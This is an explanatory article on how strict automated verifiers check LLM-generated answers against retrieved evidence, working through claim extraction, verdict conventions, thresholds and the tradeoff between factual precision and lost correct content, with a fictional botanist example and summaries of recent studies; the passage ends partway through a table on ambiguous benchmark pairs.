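# Factual precision and completeness when a strict verifier checks generated answers

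## How a generated answer is checked against retrieved evidence

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluent prose that contains false or unfounded statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One common remedy is to check the model's answer afterwards, without changing the model. A second program looks up documents on the subject, compares each statement in the answer with them, and removes or repairs any that fail the check.

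No collection of documents contains every true statement, so a check that requires confirmation for each statement also removes correct ones that the documents don't mention. The resulting answer has fewer errors but also less information. How much information is lost depends on a few design choices, which are easy to overlook because they are often made in a prompt or a default setting.

### From a draft to claims and passages

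In this example, someone asks for a short biography of Ilse Marten, a fictional botanist, and the model drafts this: "Ilse Marten was a botanist, born in Aarhus, who studied at the University of Copenhagen. She led an expedition to Greenland in 1924. Before that she taught school in Odense for two years. She died in 1960." Everything in the draft is true within the example except the year of her death, which was 1958.

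The system first splits the draft into claims, short factual statements that it can check one at a time. This draft has six: her profession, her birthplace, her university, the expedition, the teaching and the year of death. Scoring a text claim by claim goes back to FActScore (2023), which broke a text into atomic facts and measured the fraction that a reliable source supports (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *EAVer*). Later systems used the same method but widened the search from Wikipedia to the web.

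Splitting an answer into claims can change the verdict. A search engine can't find evidence for "Before that she taught school" until "she" and "that" are replaced with what they refer to. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a verifier may find evidence that he opposes regulation in health care and call the claim false, although the original sentence was right. Their extraction method, Claimify, excludes a whole sentence if the context cannot resolve an ambiguity in it, even when other parts are clear. A system that rebuilds its answer from the remaining claims could therefore lose a true statement before any verifier checks it.

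There is no natural smallest claim. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that you can keep splitting a sentence about California's plastic bag ban until you get "California exists". Any percentage of claims therefore depends partly on how finely someone splits the text.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) describes a typical pipeline. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answers a cardiology question from memory in six or seven sentences, and a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into claims. For each claim about the guidelines, a search step fetches the five passages closest to it in meaning from four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini judges the claim using only those five passages, so it misses any supporting evidence that appears only in other passages.

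Suppose the search for Marten finds an entry in a biographical dictionary. The entry confirms the first four claims, gives 1958 as the year of death and doesn't mention Odense. Evidence coverage is the share of correct claims that the retrieved evidence confirms, so here it is four out of five.

### Three verdicts, and the one that matters

The verifier, the model or program that compares claims with evidence, usually labels each claim "supported", "contradicted", or "not enough evidence". The names vary ("refuted", "unverifiable", "insufficient"), as does the boundary between "contradicted" and "not enough evidence".

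In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) distinguish unusually clearly between claims that the evidence contradicts and claims it doesn't address. They had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked samples against Wikipedia and selected websites. Under their verifier prompt, a claim is "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement that is logically incompatible with it. If the evidence does not mention the matter, the verdict must be "insufficient", because "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence." In one of the prompt's examples, the claim that a school was founded in 1920 is refuted by evidence that it was founded in 1850, but the verdict is "insufficient" if the passage covers only the school's location and art programs. A program also searched the verifier's explanations for phrases like "does not mention" and changed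 those refutations to "insufficient", which affected 2.3% of all refutations.

So the Odense claim is unsupported and the 1960 claim is contradicted. Only the second gives anyone a reason to think the model made a mistake. "Unsupported" describes the relation between a claim and a set of passages, while "false" describes the relation between a claim and the world, and the Odense claim is unsupported and true. (A contradicted claim can be true as well, if the document is out of date or simply wrong.)

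The distinction between refuted and insufficient claims matters because the insufficient verdict is common. On a random sample of articles by GPT-5-mini whose subjects have a Wikipedia page, Saeed and Razniewski found that on average 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were insufficient. Deleting only the refuted claims would barely change these articles, while deleting every unconfirmed claim would remove nearly a third of the claims examined.

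Saeed and Razniewski interpret the unverifiable claims largely as knowledge that the evidence doesn't cover. They may be right, but the audit can't establish this because nobody determined whether those claims were true, and one would also expect a model to invent things about obscure subjects. The distinction between "insufficient" and "refuted" is also somewhat uncertain. With Wikipedia as evidence, a human annotator agreed with 93.9% of the "insufficient" verdicts and 81.8% of the "refuted" ones.

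Other papers deliberately group claims that lack evidence with claims that the evidence contradicts, rather than keeping the two separate. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) labels both substantive absence of evidence and active contradiction "refute", because a scientific claim carries the burden of proof. "Refute" there means that the evidence gives no warrant for accepting the claim, which is weaker than calling it false. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has four labels but counts only "supported" claims as supported, so "unverifiable" claims are grouped with "non-factual" ones. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses both conventions, with a two-label check to build training data and a three-label check for evaluation that leaves "Not known" claims out of the score. Readers therefore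 need to know which convention a paper used to interpret its figure for "unsupported claims".

### What makes a verifier strict

Strictness is how much confirmation a verifier requires before it accepts a claim. It depends mostly on how the verifier treats the third verdict, when the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts the claim. A support-required rule keeps a claim only if the evidence confirms it, while a contradiction-only rule keeps any claim the evidence doesn't contradict. The Odense claim passes only under the contradiction-only rule.

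The cardiology pipeline follows the contradiction-only rule, rewriting refuted claims and leaving unverifiable ones in place. Many of its questions describe a particular patient, and no guideline can confirm a patient's age or symptoms, so the pipeline automatically marks all such claims unverifiable. A support-required rule would remove these details from the answer.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a check of the opposite kind as a feature of its Bedrock service. According to the feature's documentation, *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, any new information in a response counts as un-grounded. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses an extreme version of the rule that claims must have support. In one of its modes, a claim without a declared source passage counts as unsupported before any model checks it.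 Methods that declare no passages therefore score 100% unsupported. The paper attributes this figure to the policy and does not present it as an estimate of how many claims lack support.

A second setting is the score threshold, the cut-off applied to the number that many verifiers return. On Bedrock, the customer picks a value between 0 and 0.99; the service rejects 1 because it would block all content. Bedrock's default "Classic" tier lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, whereas its "Standard" tier allows for reasoning. The same response can score differently in the two tiers, so the effect of a given threshold, such as 0.7, depends on the tier. Researchers can also set the cut-off from labelled examples to guarantee a chosen error rate, a method called conformal filtering.

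A confidence threshold can overturn a correct verdict when the supporting evidence is split across passages. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran a fact-checker on 293 benchmark claims. They accepted a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if the verifier had marked at least one passage as pointing that way with confidence of 0.6 or more, and otherwise changed the verdict to "not enough information". In two cases, a pair of passages jointly supported a claim, but the verifier marked each as partial support. Neither passage was enough on its own, so the rule overturned a correct verdict. In the main test, this and similar rules overturned ten correct verdicts and repaired five wrong ones.

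A verifier also needs a rule for when sentences in the evidence disagree. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining sentence-by-sentence judgements. The "conservative" rule treats a claim as contradicted if any sentence in the reference contradicts it, however many others support it. The "average" rule takes the mean score of all sentences relevant to the claim. If three sentences put Marten in Greenland in 1924 and a garbled fourth puts her in Iceland that year, the conservative rule rejects the claim about her Greenland expedition, while the average rule may well keep it. A prompt in *ElementCheck* (2026) instead gives the verdict "not enough evidence" when different pieces of evidence support and contradict the same part of a claim. The outcome then depends on the rule for handling that third verdict.

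*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) flags an entire answer if even one claim is unfaithful, so a long answer has more chances to fail than a short one of the same quality.

### Entailment models and prompted language models

Two kinds of program do most of the verifying. One is a small entailment model, trained only to estimate whether one text implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. These three outcomes correspond directly to the three verdicts. Such models need little computation. Chen and colleagues used one with 184 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which they estimate needs about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized open language model, for the same amount of text. On biographies, it matched or beat the larger language models they prompted for confidence scores.

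The alternative is to give a general language model the claim, the evidence and written instructions, as Saeed and Razniewski did. The model can output an explanation with its verdict, and a developer can change how strict it is by rewriting a sentence of the prompt. However, the verdict can contradict the explanation. In an example from Pavlíček and colleagues, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The verifier had the right passage, and its reasoning correctly concluded that the passage refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported". A follow-up rule detected the mismatch but could only change the result to "not enough information".

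Neither entailment models nor prompted language models are better on every task. Metropolitansky and Larson tested whether extracted claims followed from their source sentences. An entailment model in its better configuration disagreed with human labels on 12 of 80 claims, while a prompted language model disagreed on five. That is a different task from the one Chen and colleagues set, and 80 claims is a small sample.

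Language models can be very lenient when they judge claims without searching for evidence. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, accepted 89% of the unsupported claims on one benchmark, and the far larger Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69%. They then trained Qwen3-8B to run the whole check itself, grouping related claims and searching when its confidence was low. Its false acceptance rate fell to 42%, with about three searches per answer.

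### What happens to a claim that fails

The simplest way for a system to act on the verdicts is to delete the claims that fail. Chen and colleagues drop every claim below the threshold and have a model merge the rest into a paragraph. Masimov and colleagues instead have GPT-5.4 rewrite the refuted claims. Their pipeline then splits and checks the new answer again, for up to three rounds.

Correction can turn into rewording a claim until it is vague enough to pass. For example, "She died in 1960" might become "she died around 1960". Masimov and colleagues call such claims narrowed. Of 18 flagged claims that an outside source supported but their guideline collection did not cover, 11 were narrowed, a result they call safe but corrosive to content. Counting deleted claims would not capture this loss.

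A system can also search for more evidence. In *RH-RAG* (2026), if too few claims in a section have support, the system turns the claims that failed into new search queries, and a revising model then rewrites only the unsupported sentences. This makes sense for the Odense claim if the system can find a document about her teaching. Or the system can withhold the whole answer. Bedrock scores the response as a whole and can replace it with a fixed message if the score is too low, so one unconfirmed sentence about Odense could in principle cause the system to withhold the entire biography. Customers can also have Bedrock report the problem and leave the response unchanged.

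### Precision, completeness and retention

Three measures keep track of what a check gains and loses. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct. Completeness is the share of the facts a good answer needs that the answer states correctly. Retention is the share of the original answer's correct claims that survive the check. Suppose a good biography of Marten needs eight facts, and that the draft's five true claims are among them. With deletion as the action, the two rules give these results:

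| Version of the answer | Claims left | Factual precision | Completeness | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 6 | 5/6 (83%) | 5/8 (63%) | – |
| After a contradiction-only check | 5 | 5/5 (100%) | 5/8 (63%) | 5/5 (100%) |
| After a support-required check | 4 | 4/4 (100%) | 4/8 (50%) | 4/5 (80%) |

Both checks remove the wrong date. The support-required check also removes the unconfirmed but true claim that Marten taught in Odense, with no gain in precision. If Marten had never taught there, the dictionary entry and the verdicts would be the same, but the contradiction-only check would leave an error in place, with a precision of 4/5, while the support-required check would reach 4/4 without losing anything true. Whether the stricter check is worthwhile therefore depends on how often unconfirmed claims are correct, which can't be determined from the verifier's output alone.

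It cannot determine factual precision either. Measured against the original facts, the draft's precision is 83%. A two-label scorer that counts "not enough evidence" as failure would give 4/6, or 67%. Saeed and Razniewski divide supported claims by supported plus refuted claims, which gives 4/5, or 80%. On their own articles, the two formulas give 68.4% and 97.1%.

High precision is also easy to get by saying very little. Chen and colleagues, who report retention as "power", note that an empty answer conventionally counts as factual. Deleting all six claims about Marten would therefore leave an answer that passes with a retention of zero.

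## What probability and decision theory predict

In the Marten example, the support-required check deleted one false claim and one true one. Whether that ratio is typical depends on the draft as well as the verifier.

### How many of the deleted claims are correct

Let p be the draft's accuracy, the share of its claims that are true. Let r be the false-rejection rate, the share of true claims that the verifier refuses, and let d be the share of false claims that it catches. Of all the claims in the draft, the check then deletes a fraction p × r that are true and a fraction (1 − p) × d that are false. So:

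share of deleted claims that are correct = pr / (pr + (1 − p)d)

If a verifier rejects 20% of true claims and 90% of false ones, it will delete 18 true claims and 9 false ones from a draft with 90 true claims and 10 false ones. Two thirds of the deleted claims are therefore true. The draft is left with 72 true claims and one false one, so its factual precision rises from 90% to 98.6%.

If a draft contains 50 true claims and 50 false ones, the same verifier deletes 10 true claims and 45 false ones, raising precision from 50% to 88.9%. Only 18% of the deleted claims were true.

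Retention is 80% in both cases, but the good draft loses two correct claims for every error removed, while the poor draft loses one for every 4.5 errors removed. This is because a good draft has more true claims to wrongly reject and fewer errors to find. At these rates, most of the claims the check deletes are true once the draft's accuracy passes about 82%.

The calculation is even shorter in odds, the number of true claims per false claim. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves that a check multiplies the odds of being correct by the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the acceptance rate for incorrect ones. Here that ratio is 80% to 10%, or 8, so the good draft's odds rise from 9:1 to 72:1 and the poor draft's from 1:1 to 8:1. If a verifier accepts true and false claims at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and precision doesn't change, however many claims the verifier deletes.

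*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to programs that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. Without search tools, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the bad references in the main test set and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the good ones. At those rates, 71.6% of its flags are correct if 30% of references are bad, but only 2.9% are correct if 0.5% are bad. Kim and colleagues want a person to review each flag, so a false flag wastes the reviewer's time, whereas a system that deleted flagged references automatically would remove a genuine one.

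These calculations hold the verifier's error rates constant while the draft changes, which may be too simple. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured "verifier gain" across 37 language models. This is the precision of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of the model that wrote them, and it would be 8.6 and 38.9 percentage points in the two cases above. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, and stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from their own model family. A better draft could therefore lower d, making the exchange worse than the formula suggests. These verifiers had no retrieved evidence, so the effect may be weaker in the systems discussed here. Verifier gain also leaves out the loss of correct content, because a rejection in that setting only triggers another attempt.

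Extra strictness can also delete many true claims while catching few additional errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) mentions a mathematics verifier that accepts only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejects 39.2% of correct ones. A claim verifier with those rates would delete about 35 true claims from the good draft, 17 more than the verifier above, and would catch less than one additional error.

### The ceiling set by evidence coverage

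Under a support-required rule, part of a 20% false-rejection rate may be unrelated to how well the verifier reads, so a better model might not fix that part.

Suppose the retrieved evidence confirms 70% of the good draft's 90 true claims. If the passages contain no errors, a perfect reader, one that never misjudges what a passage implies, keeps those 63 claims and deletes the other 27 along with the 10 false ones. Precision reaches 100%, but 73% of the deleted claims were true. Better reading can't raise the retention of true claims above 70%. A reader that overlooks the confirmation for one covered claim in ten keeps only about 57 true claims.

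A coverage of 70% is plausible. In Saeed and Razniewski's audit of articles by GPT-5-mini, coverage would be 69% if every claim with the verdict "insufficient" were true, and 82% if half were.

The contradiction-only rule has no such ceiling. A perfect reader would keep all 90 true claims, plus any false claim that the evidence fails to contradict. If the evidence contradicts six of the ten false claims, four remain and precision is 95.7%. The two rules then differ on 31 unconfirmed claims, of which 27 (87%) are true. Whether those claims should be deleted depends on how much harm an error does.

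The way a system combines its sources also changes the ceiling. Kim and colleagues searched three bibliographic databases for the title of each reference. When they flagged every reference missing from at least one database, they wrongly flagged 72.9% of the genuine ones. When they flagged only references missing from all three, the figure fell to 4.9%.

The looser rule caught only 25.1% of the bad references, against 83.5% for the stricter one, because many bad references pair a real paper's title with the wrong authors or venue. Kim and colleagues' own tool, which also looks for such contradictions, caught 82.0% while wrongly flagging 5.1%. They developed it alongside the test, so they treat that result as an upper bound.

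Average coverage can also hide large differences between answers. If documents are plentiful for seven of ten subjects and absent for the other three, average coverage is 70%, but a support-required check keeps all the true claims in seven answers and removes every claim from the other three.

### Every claim correct, or the average claim correct

A developer who wants "90% accuracy" could mean that 90% of claims should be true or that 90% of answers should contain no false claim at all. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, write both targets as formulas for medical answers:

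any-error loss = 1 if at least one kept claim is false, otherwise 0

error-share loss = false claims kept / all claims kept

An answer with 19 true claims and one false one has an any-error loss of 1 and an error-share loss of 0.05. The error share can never exceed the any-error loss, so a limit on the chance of any error also limits the average share of errors, but not the reverse. Deleting more claims can't raise the any-error loss, but it can raise the error share. If a stricter threshold removes five true claims from an answer with nine true claims and one false one, the share doubles from 10% to 20%.

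The any-error target becomes harder to meet as answers get longer. If each of n claims is true with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that all are true is qⁿ. For a 20-claim answer to have a 90% chance of being entirely true, q must be about 99.5% (the twentieth root of 0.9). That allows about one error in 190 claims, whereas an average precision of 90% allows one in ten.

| Claims in the answer | Chance that all are right if each is 90% reliable | Reliability each claim needs for a 90% chance that all are right |
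|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 97.9% |
| 20 | 12% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.8% |

This target rewards deleting claims even when they are likely to be true. If an answer makes 20 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true, the whole answer is right 67% of the time. Deleting any 15 claims raises that figure to 90%, although the remaining five are no more reliable than the deleted ones.

The same multiplication applies when a system rejects a whole answer because one claim failed. If the verifier wrongly rejects 20% of correct claims, and its mistakes are independent, an entirely correct answer with 20 claims would pass about 1% of the time.

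Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used conformal filtering to pursue the any-error target. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of false or unverifiable claims, and raising that to about 80% meant removing around half of all claims. Relaxing the target, so that only a set fraction of the kept claims had to be correct, brought small gains. This may be partly because a single error in an answer with fewer than ten claims brings precision below 90%, so requiring such an answer to be at least 90% correct is the same as requiring it to be entirely correct.

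### What changes when errors cluster

Claims in the same answer are rarely independent, because they share a subject and the model generates each one based on those before it. Aksu gives bounds for the steps of a process that hold under any dependence, and they apply equally to claims. The probability that all the claims are right is at least 1 minus the sum of their individual error probabilities, and at most the probability that the least reliable claim is right.

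If an answer contains 20 claims and each is 99.5% likely to be correct, the probability that all of them are correct is between 90% and 99.5%. A reliability of 99.5% per claim is therefore always enough to meet the 90% target, and clustering of errors can only lower the reliability needed. In the extreme case, where the claims in an answer are either all right or all wrong, 90% per claim is enough because nine answers in ten are then entirely right.

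It is less clear how strongly errors cluster in practice. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that claims following an unsupported claim were 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported as claims following a supported one, and that this ratio rose with model size. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that answers with no errors so far usually stay correct, while answers that are mostly wrong so far continue to contain errors. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) also found that a run of errors lowers accuracy on the facts that follow. However, *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) found only weak dependence between the faithfulness of one sentence and the next.

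Even a ratio of 1.71, the top of Chakrabarti's range, has little effect if each claim influences only the next one. With an average accuracy of 90%, it raises the chance that all 20 claims are right from 12% to about 14%. Differences in accuracy between subjects matter far more. If the model is 99% accurate on half of its subjects and 81% accurate on the other half, the average is still 90%, but the chance that all 20 claims are right is 42%. If a check could tell the two kinds of subject apart, there would be little reason to delete anything from answers on the more accurate half.

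### The break-even rule

Both accuracy targets leave out what an error costs the reader. Suppose a true claim brings a benefit b, a false claim has a cost c, and an omitted claim counts as zero. If a claim has probability q of being true, stating it is worth qb − (1 − q)c on average. That value is zero or more when:

q ≥ c / (b + c)

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends a version of this rule for testing language models. A correct answer scores one point, "I don't know" scores zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t. At t = 90%, the penalty is nine points.

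If a wrong detail in an answer to a casual question about a film does as much harm as a right one does good, then c equals b, and the system should state any claim that is at least 50% likely to be true. If a false claim about a drug dose does 19 times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 95%. Stating a claim that is 80% likely to be true gains 0.6b on average for the film question and loses 3b on average for the drug question.

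A verifier's verdict changes the probability that a claim is true, but whether to keep the claim also depends on the threshold for that answer. In the draft with 90 true claims and 10 false ones, a rejected claim still has a 67% chance of being true. The rule would keep it in the answer about the film and delete it from the answer about the dose. In the 50–50 draft, a rejected claim has an 18% chance of being true, and the rule would delete it from both answers. Even an accepted claim in that draft has only an 89% chance, which is below the medical threshold.

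The value of the whole answer, in units of b, shows the same pattern. An empty answer is worth zero.

| Draft | Use | Value before the check | Value after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 true, 10 false | Casual | 80 | 71 |
| 90 true, 10 false | Medical | −100 | 53 |
| 50 true, 50 false | Casual | 0 | 35 |
| 50 true, 50 false | Medical | −900 | −55 |

The check makes the good casual answer slightly worse but turns the good medical answer from harmful to useful. With the poor draft, the medical system should say nothing. No single level of strictness is right for all four rows. Kim and colleagues similarly conclude that a citation checker with few false flags suits reviewers who are short of time, while one that catches more fabrications is better when missing one would do serious harm.

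Medical answers don't always need a high threshold, because leaving something out can also do harm. In an example from *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), a false alarm has a loss of 100 and a missed event has a loss of 500, so acting is worthwhile once the event's probability reaches one in six. The losses may be similar for a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, in which case the warning and the dose could need different thresholds within the same answer.

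Making a claim vaguer raises q but lowers b. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) point out that a model may be unsure of someone's exact date of birth but confident about the year. The year is more likely to be right but gives the reader less information.

All of this requires probabilities that match how often claims are actually true. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeded a target in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Similarly, a claim that a verifier scores at 0.95 may not have a 95% chance of being true.

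### Testable predictions

The derivations imply that strict checking should cost the most correct content under four conditions:

- Accurate drafts. If the same verifier checks drafts of increasing accuracy, it should delete more correct claims per error removed. Retention need not change, so a study that reports only retention could miss the effect.
- Poor evidence coverage. Under a support-required rule, retention should fall with coverage, and a better verifier should not lift it above the covered share. More documents should raise it, as should a switch to the contradiction-only rule.
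- Long answers. The loss should grow with length when the system requires every claim to be correct or rejects the whole answer for one failure. Clustered errors should weaken the effect, and a fixed threshold applied claim by claim should not produce it.
- Scores that separate true from false badly. To catch 90% of errors, a verifier with random scores must also delete about 90% of the true claims, while one that ranks every true claim above every false one need delete none.

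## Which correct claims verifiers reject

The calculations above used one false-rejection rate for all true claims, but in practice a verifier rejects some kinds of true claim far more often than others. Researchers identify these kinds by comparing the verifier's verdicts with human labels, which are often wrong too, or with a second verifier's verdicts.

### Claims that the evidence doesn't confirm

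*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a typical pipeline on MedExpert, a set of 540 questions about mental health and prenatal care, with long free-text answers in which clinicians had highlighted the false parts. The pipeline split the answers into 27,751 claims and retrieved ten passages for each, from a collection of 30.3 million taken from biomedical papers, textbooks and a clinical reference work. GPT-5.4 then judged each claim "supported", "refuted", "no evidence" or, if the passages conflicted, "ambiguous".

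The main measure was F1, which is high only if the verifier catches most errors and most of its flags are right. On SciFact and SciFact-Open, two sets of scientific claims with known evidence, F1 was about 0.7 once the pipeline retrieved that evidence. On MedExpert, where evidence may not exist, F1 was 0.06.

Most of that gap arises because errors are rarer in MedExpert. Clinicians marked about 2% of its sentences as wrong, whereas 32% of the SciFact-Open claims are false, and F1 falls when errors are rarer even if the verifier works equally well. If errors were as rare in SciFact-Open, the same performance would give an F1 of only 0.08 to 0.16, depending on which verdicts count as flags. GPT-5.4 still refuted a much smaller share of the errors in MedExpert (17%) than in SciFact-Open (79%).

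F1 measures how well a verifier finds errors, so it doesn't show how many true claims a system would delete. That share can be worked out from the other rates that Huang and colleagues report:

| Correct items | Rejected if only "refuted" fails | Rejected if "no evidence" fails too | Rejected if only "supported" passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,291 true claims in CovidFact, a set of claims about COVID-19 | 4% | 30% | 40% |
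| 139 MedExpert sentences that clinicians first marked as wrong, then cleared | 12% | 29% | 39% |
| 9,950 MedExpert sentences that clinicians never marked | 6% | 23% | 32% |

The contradiction-only rule produces the fewest false rejections in each row, and the support-required rule produces the most, three to ten times as many. The support-required rule also catches more errors, 76% instead of 34% in CovidFact and 56% instead of 26% among the MedExpert sentences that clinicians re-examined. Across all of MedExpert, it caught about 60 more of the marked errors but rejected about 2,600 more unmarked sentences, or roughly 40 for each additional error caught.

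The MedExpert labels are not very reliable. When five clinicians re-examined the 225 sentences originally marked as wrong, they judged 139 (62%) factually correct. They could see how six verifiers had voted, which may have influenced them. Nobody re-examined the unmarked sentences, so some of those probably contain errors. The test also rejects a whole sentence if any claim in it fails, and the average sentence has 2.7 claims, so a system that deletes single claims would lose a smaller share.

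Huang and colleagues identify three causes of failure: gaps in coverage, failure to find the right passage, and a poor match between passage and claim. To estimate coverage, they searched their medical collection for the titles of each dataset's original sources. It held 90% of the sources for SciFact but only 14% of those for CovidFact, which relies on news articles and other web pages. This fits the table, where the verifier rarely refuted a true CovidFact claim but often found nothing to confirm it. Reading the passages better can't fix this, because the collection lacks most of CovidFact's sources.

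Searching more widely can supply missing documents, but it also brings in weaker ones. One MedExpert answer treated "orthostatic hypotension" as another name for dizziness on standing, when it is a drop in blood pressure that can cause it. GPT-5.4 refuted the claim using the medical collection but accepted it after a Google search, partly because a hospital's website used the two terms interchangeably. On the re-examined sentences, the pipeline caught 17% of errors with Google and 26% with the medical collection.

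The search step may miss the right passage even when the collection contains it. With MedCPT, a search model trained on medical text, GPT-5.4 returned "no evidence" for 26% of the claims in the re-examined sentences. With Qwen3, a general-purpose search model, that fell to 8%, and "supported" verdicts rose from 65% to 78%. A rule that requires support would therefore delete 22% of the claims with Qwen3, compared with 35% with MedCPT. Some of the newly supported claims may be false, since these percentages cover both true and false claims.

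Sometimes a passage supports the claim but states the fact in a different form. An answer might give the adult dose of ibuprofen as 400 mg, while the passage gives 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The two agree for anyone who weighs between 40 and 80 kg, but the verifier has to do the conversion and decide which patients the claim is about. To confirm that older patients need a lower dose of some drug, the verifier may have to combine a passage linking age to weaker liver function with one linking weaker liver function to dosage.

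Some verifiers also treat evidence that merely differs from a claim as contradicting it. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the mistakes in the verifiers' explanations. It found this mistake in 6% of GPT-5.4's explanations and 22% of those from Gemma 3, a smaller open model. These figures are rough, because Claude's labels for reasoning mistakes agreed only moderately with human labels.

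The verifiers differed mostly in strictness, so replacing one with another helped little. Given the same passages, Gemma 3 refuted at least one claim in 4% of the correct sentences and 8% of the wrong ones. The figures were 12% and 26% for GPT-5.4, and 18% and 35% for Mistral Small 3. All three flagged wrong sentences about twice as often as correct ones. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at eight times the length didn't raise the share of errors it caught.

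### Claims on which two verifiers disagree

Many products have no human labels, so the obvious way to check a verifier is with a second one. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, tried this in an audit of Reddit Answers, a search tool that writes one answer from many users' comments and links to the comments it used. They asked it 10,000 questions, three times each.

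They then ran two verifiers on 2,000 claims from the answers to see whether the linked comments supported them. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, flagged 28.8% as unsupported. A prompted language model flagged 11.0%, and 8.7% were flagged by both. If Reddit deleted the flagged claims, the loss would depend heavily on the rule:

| Delete a claim if | Claims deleted | Share of the 2,000 |
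|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck flags it | 576 | 28.8% |
| The language model flags it | 220 | 11.0% |
| Either flags it | 622 | 31.1% |
| Both flag it | 174 | 8.7% |

MiniCheck flagged 79% of the claims that the language model flagged, but the language model flagged only 30% of those that MiniCheck flagged. Most of the disagreement is therefore over 402 claims, a fifth of the total, that only MiniCheck flagged. If the language model is right about these claims, MiniCheck would wrongly delete them, but if MiniCheck is right, the language model lets them through unsupported.

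The verdicts aren't enough to tell which it is. Requiring both verifiers to agree doesn't prevent every error either, because both can make the same mistake, and some of the 174 claims may well have support. For this reason, Goyal and colleagues don't treat either percentage as a precise estimate.

Even perfect verdicts would leave the truth of the claims open, because they concern only support, and a Reddit comment can itself be false.

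Reddit Answers rewrites personal stories as general advice, which may explain some of the disagreement. In a sample of 1,000 questions, words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the answers. For example, a user may write that a medicine took a month to work, and the answer may say that it can take a month. A lenient verifier will probably accept this, while a strict one may reject it because a single case doesn't support a general statement, and neither is clearly wrong.

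### Ambiguous claims and wrong labels

Borderline cases like this are common in benchmarks for testing verifiers. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 pairs of a document and a statement from 14 such benchmarks. Each pair came with a label for whether the document supports the statement. Four language models checked every pair. If a model disagreed with the label and three automated judges approved its reasoning, two team members examined the pair by hand.

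They examined 344 pairs where the model disagreed with the label and the disagreement had passed the judges' screening. The label was wrong in 117 of them (6.7% of the full set) and debatable in 159 (9.1%). The model was clearly mistaken in only the other 68, about one in five of the pairs examined.

Seo and colleagues made a benchmark called ClearFacts by correcting the wrong labels and moving the debatable pairs to a second set, GrayFacts. Their counts imply that about 70 or more of the 117 corrections changed "not supported" to "supported". Tuning a verifier to the original labels would therefore have taught it to reject some supported claims. MiniCheck ranked second of nine verifiers on the original labels but fifth on ClearFacts, as one would expect if the original labels favoured a strict verifier.

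The screening method may have exaggerated this pattern. It could find a wrong label only if at least one of the four models gave a different one, and those models tend to accept borderline statements. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their percentages to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the data.

They sorted the debatable pairs by the main reason for doubt. The last three columns show how often each verifier accepted the statement. The verifiers are OpenAI's o1 with written instructions only, o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt, and MiniCheck.

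| Kind of ambiguity | Share of GrayFacts | Example | o1, instructions | o1, examples | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 38% | The statement gives a person's full name, but the document doesn't | 87% | 60% | 63% |
| Language | 30% | A key word is vague or has two meanings | 81% | 55% | 49% |
| Knowledge | 20% | The reader must know that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club | 84% | 53% | 59% |
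| Numbers | 10% | The document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000 | 100% | 94% | 31% |

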